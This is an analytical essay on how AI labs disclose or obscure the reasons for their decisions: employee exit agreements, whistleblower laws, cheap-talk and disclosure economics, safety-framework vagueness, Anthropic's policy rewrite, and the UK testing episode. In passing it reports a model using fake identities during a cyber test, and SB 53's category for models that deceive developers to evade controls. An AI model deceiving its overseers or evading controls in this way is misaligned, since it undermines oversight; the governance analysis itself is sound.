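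The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter directly addressed the government's concern if that concern was the technique, but if it was foreign intelligence services more generally, it is harder to see what had changed in two and a half weeks.

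### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees are less involved in a lab's decisions than its directors are, and they usually sign more restrictive contracts. A confidentiality clause covers information the company wants to keep secret, while a non-disparagement clause covers criticism, even if every fact in it is true and already public.

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Signatories who broke it could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although nearly $2 million was at stake. Jacob Hilton, another former researcher, signed, and said he did so only to keep his equity. He said the agreement also forbade him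 to reveal that it existed.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. He said that the provision should never have been in any company document and that he was embarrassed that he hadn't known about it. OpenAI dropped the practice. But a threat can still silence people who don't know that the company will never carry it out, and Hilton and Kokotajlo both believed that their equity was at risk.

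A secret agreement of this kind also leads the public to misread silence. Suppose that 30% of the people who leave a lab have serious concerns about safety, that 60% of those with concerns will voice them if they are free to, and that nobody else criticises the lab. When someone leaves quietly, an observer should lower her estimate of the chance that this person was worried from 30% to about 15%. If an agreement reduces the share who speak from 60% to 5%, she should lower it only to about 29%, so silence is nearly worthless as evidence. An observer who doesn't know about the agreement will still lower her estimate to about 15%, which is too low. The numbers are invented, but any similar ones would produce an error in the same direction.

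In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to set up anonymous ways of raising concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

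The following month, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements had unlawfully discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the commission about possible securities violations. An employee could therefore be free to report such a violation to the SEC but still be bound by contract when speaking to a newspaper.

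### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

Since 2024, lawmakers have started to write protections with AI companies in mind. The table compares two that are in force with the main federal proposal.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Cover the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | A bill, still before Congress in August 2026 |
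| **Who** | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, former staff and others with a work connection | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| **What they can report** | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers that a company has failed to address, and security lapses that could let someone steal the technology |
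| **To whom** | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate | The company's internal channel or a public authority | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and superiors or colleagues who can act |
| **Does it protect disclosure to the public?** | No | Yes, under certain conditions | No |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach probably fell well below that threshold, so an employee who had warned the attorney general about it beforehand might have had to show that OpenAI was violating SB 53 to qualify for the law's whistleblower protections. Those protections also exclude most of a lab's workforce. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility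 to late amendments. Other employees in California can use a general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of legal violations.

The federal bill, the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is broader. An employee could report a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger need not be catastrophic, and the employee need only reasonably believe it exists. If the company retaliated, she could get her job back with double the lost pay. No contract could waive these rights, so an agreement like the one OpenAI offered Kokotajlo couldn't stop anyone from going to a regulator.

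Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which tracks it, lists its referral to a committee that same day and no further action by June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress is under heavy pressure to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

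Supporters of the bill have found gaps in it too. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn that it could leave out employees who report breaches of state AI laws, such as SB 53, and evaluators contracted to test labs' models. An evaluator's staff may know a lot about a lab's model, but someone else pays them, which is probably why the bill's definition of an employer doesn't cover them well.

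The EU is the main exception to protecting only reports made to authorities or superiors. Its rules can protect a worker who goes public if she has reported to an authority and it hasn't taken appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months. They can also protect her if she has good reason to think there is an imminent danger to the public, or that an authority would ignore her or expose her to retaliation. But her disclosure must still concern a breach of EU law.

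There are good reasons to send whistleblowers to an authority first. An official can read a trade secret without publishing it, ask for the company's side, and order an inspection. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes the problem for legislators as how to protect useful disclosures without sacrificing companies' legitimate interest in secrecy. Reports to a newspaper would offer less protection against an employee who is mistaken or has a grudge.

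A worker can lawfully report a danger to the authority, though, and the public may never hear of it. The laws are also poorly suited to disputes about motives. Suppose a researcher knows that her lab held back a model because it was short of computers, while its leaders blamed the danger of misuse. Withholding the model endangered nobody, so she would have something to report only if the leaders' statement was false enough to break a disclosure law or mislead investors. If she suspected that it misled investors, she could go to the SEC. That is more likely to happen at a company that sells shares to the public, because it has more investors to mislead. Under any of the American laws, she would still be explaining the decision to the public at her own risk.

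### What a departing employee can establish

Some people who leave a lab publicly explain why anyway. In February 2026, the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI and objected in *The New York Times* to its approach to advertising in ChatGPT. The same month, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, published a resignation letter about a world in peril and the difficulty of acting on one's values, including inside the company. In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon. She argued that the company had rushed to announce the agreement before defining limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

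These statements are good evidence of why the three left, but weaker evidence of why the companies acted as they did. Hitzig could show that advertising was her decisive reason for resigning, but not the executives' decisive reason for introducing it. Sharma's letter didn't identify a particular decision, so nobody could confirm or refute it as an account of one. Kalinowski's claim was the easiest to check because it was about the order of events. Dated drafts of the agreement and the announcement would show whether the limits were ready in time. Her complaint was about how OpenAI made the decision, which brings it closer to a safety reason in the broad sense.

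A person's job also affects what they know about a decision and how outsiders judge their account of it. Jan Leike jointly led the OpenAI team responsible for keeping very powerful AI under human control. When he left in May 2024, he complained that management had not given the team the resources it had promised. He was well placed to know what his team had received, but less able to know whether management had broken its promise out of indifference to safety, a shortage of computers, or doubts about the team's research. Later that month he joined Anthropic, a competitor. A sceptic could argue that his new job gave him a reason to criticise OpenAI, but a researcher who sincerely thought OpenAI was careless might have made the same move.

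Giving up money makes a statement more convincing. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose nearly $2 million is strong evidence that he believed his warnings, but it doesn't show that he was right about the risks or that he knew why OpenAI's leaders had made a particular choice.

Dismissals are harder to interpret because the company also gives its own explanation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said that her concerns played no part in the firing and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The timing gives her account some support, but safety executives raise concerns often, so a dismissal for any reason would often come soon after an objection.

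The federal bill addresses this uncertainty by borrowing its burden of proof from an existing law that protects airline workers. An employee would first have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to produce clear and convincing evidence, from its own records, that it would have dismissed her even without the report. The bill also gives either side the right to a jury trial once a case reaches federal court. But employers often settle such cases before trial, and the settlement usually includes a new confidentiality agreement.

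## When do labs choose to be vague?

Legal duties can explain why a board says nothing, but they don't explain why a company uses vague words when it could lawfully be precise. OpenAI promised, in a framework it wrote itself, to work with outside evaluators only "when available and feasible". No law required that wording, and OpenAI could have listed the circumstances in which it would turn evaluators away.

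Strategic ambiguity is wording that a speaker keeps vague on purpose. A speaker may do this so that each audience can read the wording favourably. The phrase "did not mandate removal" in OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review allowed such readings, whether or not anyone intended it. Vague wording can also leave the speaker free to decide later, as "when available and feasible" does.

### Why a lab can't simply give a number

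Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 paper *Strategic Information Transmission* presents the standard model of cheap talk. It shows that when nobody can check a speaker's claims, vague claims can be believable where precise ones are not.

Suppose a lab knows how safe its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The public hears what the lab says and forms an estimate. The public wants its estimate to be correct, but the lab wants it to be 0.05 too high. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the estimate and the one it wanted.

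If the public believed exact figures, a lab whose model was at 0.60 would report 0.65. The public would learn to subtract 0.05, so the lab would report 0.70, and the figures would soon be meaningless.

The lab can credibly send three coarse messages. It says "low" if the model is below about 0.13, "middle" if it is between 0.13 and 0.47, and "high" if it is above 0.47. The public takes the midpoint of each range, so it estimates 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A lab whose model is at 0.40 would like the public to think 0.45, but these estimates are too far apart to allow such a small exaggeration. Saying "high" would lead the public to estimate 0.73, which is further from 0.45 than the 0.30 it would estimate from "middle", so the lab truthfully says "middle".

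With a bias of 0.05, each range has to be 0.2 wider than the one below it, which is four times the bias. This limits how many ranges fit on the scale. In general, N messages can be credible only if 2N(N − 1) times the bias is less than 1. Here that product is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three messages can be credible.

| How much better the lab wants to look | Most messages that can be credible | Share of models covered by the most flattering message |
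|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 53% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 70% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% |

At a bias of 0.25 or more, the public learns nothing, because every lab would describe its model the same way. At smaller biases, the most flattering message is also the vaguest. "Our safeguards are appropriate" could describe anything from a barely passable model to an excellent one, so the public learns much less from it than from a lab's admission that its safeguards are inadequate.

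This vagueness hurts the lab too. With a bias of 0.05, its average loss is about seven times what it would be if it could commit to reporting the exact figure. A lab with nothing to hide therefore has a reason to want someone to check its claims.

Labs speak to several audiences at once, and they don't always want to look safer. When Anthropic called Mythos "strikingly capable" of finding security flaws, the phrase may have appealed to customers and alarmed regulators. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that addressing two audiences publicly can make a statement more credible, because an exaggeration that helps the speaker with one audience hurts with the other. A private briefing to investors lacks this check.

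### Why silence is not always a confession

The situation changes if the lab can prove what it says. Suppose labs have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and can publish or withhold a score but can't fake it. If every lab withheld its score, the public would assume each one scored the average, 50. Labs that scored above 50 would then publish. The public would work out that the remaining labs average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the worst lab has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, and it implies that anyone who withholds evidence has something bad to hide.

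This doesn't work for AI labs, for at least three reasons. If it did, people would already know most of what they want to know.

Publishing even good test results can hurt a lab, because they might help attackers, competitors or someone suing it. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added this kind of harm to the model. If publishing hurts a lab as much as losing 10 points would, labs that score below 20 stay silent, and the public correctly assumes that they average 10. If it hurts as much as losing 30 points, every lab below 60 stays silent, and the public can't tell a lab that scored 55 from one that scored 5.

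Outsiders may also not know whether the evidence exists. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that companies with bad news can stay silent because outsiders can't distinguish them from companies with nothing to publish. Suppose a lab's score on a test is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. If the public thinks there is an even chance that the lab ran the test, a lab that ran it and scored below about 41 will keep quiet. Even if the public is 90% sure that the lab ran it, a lab that scored below about 24 will keep quiet. For the same reason, outsiders could not tell from OpenAI's silence in early July 2026 that there had been suspicious activity in its cyber evaluation.

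Finally, a lab can't prove its motives, even though it can publish its test results. A lab that acted purely for safety can't distinguish itself from one that didn't, so unravelling never starts. A lab's failure to prove its motives therefore isn't a sign of guilt. Silence is more suspicious when it concerns a fact that the lab certainly has and could easily publish, such as who approved a release.

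### How sixteen companies reported on their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments to test models before release, protect them from theft and report their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024.

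The 16 companies scored worst on securing model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Their average score was 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence from the company, which may still have protected its weights. The companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some may have withheld details of their security to protect it, or may not have been free to reveal what they had shared with governments. Some of the companies that scored zero largely don't develop models, so the commitment to protect weights hardly applied to them.

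Verrecchia and Dye would expect companies to stay silent about their security, because disclosure has drawbacks and outsiders can't tell a company with weak security from one that is discreet or has little to protect. But those drawbacks can't justify all of the silence. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and a company can say that it has one without describing how it works.

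Wang and colleagues often found the wording of the commitments so vague that they had to devise their own criteria for what counted as keeping a promise. The six companies that scored highest all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. They may be more conscientious than the rest, or they may just have more people writing documentation.

### What the safety frameworks leave open

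Labs choose the wording of their own safety frameworks, so these are a better place to look for deliberate vagueness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what a framework commits a company to on paper, so a careful company that wrote down few commitments would score badly.

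Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. It was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

The simplest innocent explanation for vagueness is that nobody knows enough to be precise. Stelling and colleagues grant that discretion may be sensible when the technology is so uncertain. Their results allow a rough test of this explanation. For each area, they calculated the score a company would get by adopting the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks.

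| Area | Median score | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Treating risk | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies' vagueness about risk analysis may reflect scientific uncertainty. Even their best practices combined score only 39%, which suggests that the whole industry is still working out what to write. Governance covers who makes decisions, who audits them and what the company publishes, and scientific uncertainty can't account for most of the vagueness there. The best governance practices combined score 75%, so some companies have found ways to be specific, but the median score is only 20%. Neglect might explain the gap, since a young company may never have decided who its risk officer is.

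Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework assigns some approvals to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gives several internal councils as examples. A reader can't tell which council would decide about a particular model, or whether one council's objection would be enough to stop it. Google may reasonably have wanted to avoid rewriting the document whenever it reorganised its committees, but it could keep the general phrase and announce after each release which body had approved the model.

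The need to adapt is a better excuse for vague thresholds. Suppose a lab promises to pause if a model passes half the tasks in a certain hacking test. A year later the tasks have leaked into the training data, so a harmless model passes most of them. The lab must stop for no good reason or break its promise. Lawmakers face a similar choice between a precise rule, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, and a vaguer standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. The standard adapts better to fog or an empty road. But a court decides what was reasonable when a driver and a victim disagree, whereas a lab that promises "appropriate" safeguards usually decides for itself what was appropriate.

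Vague wording can also come from disagreement. Three executives drafting a threshold might disagree about when to stop work on a model. One would stop if it succeeded in 20% of simulated attacks, another would wait until 50%, and the third until 80%. All three could still sign a sentence about models that "significantly increase" the risk. They aren't hiding a threshold from the public, because they never agreed on one, so outsiders who later argue about what the lab meant by "significantly" are looking for an intention that never existed. The executives will still have to settle their disagreement when a finished model is waiting and a delay is expensive.

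The law has also given labs a less innocent reason to be vague, which is to avoid penalties. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a lab promises to pause at a definite threshold, failing to pause plainly breaks that promise, but it could hardly violate a statement that it "may consider" pausing.

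### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic made the best documented change of this kind. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

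Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments", and promised to grade its progress towards them openly.

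Anthropic said its main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, they set the pace, and the developer that paused may lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Whether a pause by one lab makes the world less safe depends on how much its competitors gain. Suppose a careful lab adds 1 point a year to the risk of a catastrophe and two careless labs add 4 points each, for a total of 9. The careful lab then pauses. If its customers and researchers move to the other two labs and raise their contributions to 5 points each, the total rises to 10. If the other two carry on as before, the total falls to 8. Nobody outside the labs can measure the real numbers. Anthropic wrote only that a pause by one developer "could result" in a less safe world.

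A critic can reply that any lab could use the same argument, including the most reckless one. The argument also gets stronger as competition increases, which is when an unconditional promise would have restrained the company most. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies that measure risk against their competitors could let their standards slip together. On this reading, Anthropic kept its promise while it was easy to keep and dropped it when that might soon change.

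Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected people to be upset. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, which gives only his personal views, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But he admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

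That defence fits the text of the old policy, but it also means that many readers had thought the policy firmer than it was. In the new version, Anthropic commits to less and is more open about how little it is committing to. Outsiders may be able to predict the company's behaviour better from an openly weak commitment than from a strong one that it can withdraw.

The revision made some things vaguer but was specific about others. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, including its reasoning about whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also gave a working threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, namely a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. For other thresholds, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which tests or protections would be needed. It conceded that this flexibility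 had a drawback, because one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

How a company publishes revisions also affects how easily outsiders can judge them. Anthropic lists a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which changed the most. A redline of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable, and the company explained its main change in the introduction. Still, to find out which smaller promises had disappeared, readers had to compare the old and new documents themselves. By 8 July Anthropic had reached version 3.4, its fourth revision in under five months.

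Later that summer, Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents, although it had given up its unconditional promise to pause. This supports the critics' reading less than they might have expected, because a company that had weakened its policy only to avoid ever pausing would probably have found a way to carry on. But the pause was short, and OpenAI had also paused, so Anthropic was not falling behind a competitor that kept going at full speed.

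### Did Anthropic refuse British testers?

Sometimes outsiders can't tell whether a lab chose its vague wording or had little choice. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations. They are the same model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, did not get Mythos 5.1, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

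The institute depends on labs' voluntary cooperation. Once Fable 5.1 was public, the institute's staff could presumably use it like anyone else, but the model's stricter safeguards would prevent them from seeing some of what it could do for a skilled attacker.

Early reports described Anthropic as avoiding scrutiny. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that the company had "declined to submit" Mythos 5.1 to the UK's safety testing institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that similar American organisations had received it. The institute had reported in July that the earlier Mythos 5 used fake identities during a cyber test, which gave Anthropic a possible motive. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) put that finding in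 its headline, but noted that Anthropic had neither explained the exclusion nor connected it to the July report.

Anthropic's published reply was a single sentence in its announcement, which said that the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes this alongside the British government's statement that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. Both statements could be true whether Anthropic had refused to submit the model, the White House had intervened, or the paperwork was late.

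On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic declined to comment.

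The request now looks like the best explanation. Anthropic had excluded every organisation outside the United States, which it would be unlikely to do just to punish one British agency for an awkward report. There was also a precedent in June, when the government began to relax its export controls and Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that the government had approved. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both labs, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

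However, Jones reports that the institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Anthropic left the institute out. If the policy covered every new frontier model, OpenAI should have withheld Astra too. American officials may have already finished testing Astra, or the request may have reached OpenAI later. The White House may also have asked both companies and only Anthropic complied, in which case Anthropic's own judgement played some part. The date of the request and the names of the models it covered would probably settle this, but neither is public.

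Anthropic could have written in September that the US government had asked it to wait, unless the request was confidential. It may have kept quiet to avoid embarrassing officials who had shut off its models three months earlier. If so, the company chose to be vague, but under pressure. Its mention of coordinating with the government was a truthful hint, but it left out the most useful fact, which was whether the government had asked for the restriction.

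In October the US government dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to questions. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, as saying he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Anthropic's treatment of the institute should now be better evidence of its own preferences, because if it left the institute out again, it could no longer give September's request as the reason.

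## What do disclosure laws and outside assessors reveal about reasons?

No one was required to publish the White House's request about British testers, but labs must publish some other things. California has required safety documents from large AI developers since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside assessors work inside their offices, and Anthropic must now make certain announcements to its public shareholders.

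How much disclosure laws and outside assessors help depends on whether they cover facts, grounds or reasons. If a lab delays a model by six weeks, the length of the delay and the model's test scores are facts. Someone who knows them can still be wrong about the grounds for the delay, for instance if the worst scores arrived the day after the leaders had decided. Someone who knows the grounds may still not know the decisive reason.

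### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, and reviews test results before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. The developer chooses how much detail to give on each topic, so readers learn the general procedure but not how the developer applied it to a particular model.

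When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. This gives the public facts and probably some of the grounds for the release, since the developer's leaders presumably saw the same results. But the developer doesn't have to name who approved the release or describe the alternatives.

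The law requires this report only when a developer releases a model. A release means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software, so the April launch probably counted as a release even though the general public had no access. If so, Anthropic would have had to state any general restrictions on how people could use the model, but not why it had excluded everyone other than its partners.

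The public learns even less about a model that a lab uses only internally. A large developer must assess the catastrophic risks of using its models internally and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so a newspaper couldn't use a records request to find out what OpenAI had concluded about its unreleased models before the September pause.

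SB 53 comes closest to requiring reasons when a lab rewrites its rules. A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change. But a good justification may not be the reason the company made the change. Anthropic, for example, justified dropping its promise to pause by arguing that pausing alone could leave less careful developers in front. It could have published the same argument whether its leaders found it persuasive from the start or decided for commercial reasons and looked for an argument afterwards. The law also doesn't require a marked-up copy, so readers may have to find the smaller changes themselves.

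The developer has 15 days to report a serious incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The report gives the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to cover what managers knew or why they let a test continue. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach happened during a cyber evaluation and is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. The public will see only anonymised totals, with the first due from January 2027.

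SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The ban could apply to a lab that exaggerates a danger as well as one that hides it, but it is harder to apply to a false motive. A lab that is short of computers might announce that it is holding back a model because of a danger, and the danger may be real. A state lawyer could argue that the lab had misled the public about its management of the risk, but she would have to prove that the danger wasn't the reason for holding the model back. The law also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

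Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but not to avoid embarrassment. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Most of the evidence about Altman's dismissal came out in less time than that, so a court or a regulator could still compare the two versions after a dispute had become public. But the duty covers only documents that the law requires, which don't include a board's discussion of its chief executive.

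### New York's deadlines and Illinois's auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble SB 53, and it imposes the same basic duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that developers must also register and supply corporate information, and that the act lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections.

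The act is more definite about penalties than about reporting reasons. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general can seek them when a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a statement the act forbids. A 72-hour deadline will get facts to officials sooner, but officials who learn that a model escaped still won't know why someone let the test run.

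Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The details here come from the engrossed bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version that may differ from the signed act.

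Under the bill, the auditor checks whether the lab has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. If the lab has materially departed from the rules, the auditor's report must contain "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale". This is the only provision in the three state laws that requires someone outside the lab to write down why the lab did something. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the lab published under the act and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit, such as the maintenance log if managers claim they skipped a test because the tool was broken.

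But the duty to explain applies only when a lab deviates from its framework, and a lab can hardly deviate from a promise to "consider" pausing. The labs with the vaguest frameworks will therefore have the least to explain, unless auditors refuse to accept vague wording. Auditors also have no reason to discuss a cautious decision, such as withholding a model, because it doesn't breach anything.

The audit may reveal more about safety reasons in the broad sense. The auditor has to assess the lab's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real power. It would be hard to judge their power without asking whether anyone had overruled them. The bill doesn't mention board minutes, so an auditor and a lab could reasonably disagree about whether the auditor needs them to answer that question.

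For security, labs can require the auditor to read documents on their premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. A lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The bill lets the attorney general and the state's emergency agency see the report on request, but the lab may make the same redactions to their copy. A lab that removed the auditor's explanation of a deviation as a trade secret would have to justify the removal in general terms, and would keep the full report for as long as it deployed a model and for five years afterwards.

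### The European Union's code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gets closer to what an outsider would want to know. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Before putting one of the most capable models on the European market, a signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

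In a part of that report titled "Reasons for proceeding", the company must justify in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must also set out the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The company therefore gives an account of its reasons near the time of the decision. If a company wrote that its justification depended on a filter blocking nearly all attacks, and users soon got past the filter, the AI Office could ask why the model was still on sale.

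The public gets much less, because officials have to keep the full report confidential and signatories publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. When a company changes its framework, it records how and why and gives the AI Office the full version, while other readers may see only a summary. Companies also report serious incidents to the office, within two to fifteen days depending on the harm.

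There is a good argument for this division. A frank account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and companies might write a blander one if they expected competitors to read it. The AI Office can also compare several companies' reports, which outsiders cannot do. But the public benefits only indirectly, because someone who distrusts a lab's stated reason has to trust that an official has read the longer version and would have objected.

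The section on reasons concerns decisions to go ahead. A company that withholds a model from the market doesn't have to give the AI Office or California a release report explaining the delay. Lawmakers had an obvious reason to write the rules this way, since releasing a dangerous model can hurt people and withholding it usually doesn't. But the rules therefore do little to settle disputes over why a company held a model back, such as whether Anthropic was short of computers in April or whether OpenAI was hiding a failed training run in September.

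### What Anthropic's investors will be told

Unlike the state laws and the EU code, securities law deals with the dismissal of a chief executive, though only to a limited extent. Listed American companies have to file a public Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission after certain important events, usually within four business days. Item 5.02 of the form covers the departure of directors and senior officers. Anthropic has had to file these forms since it became a public company in November 2026.

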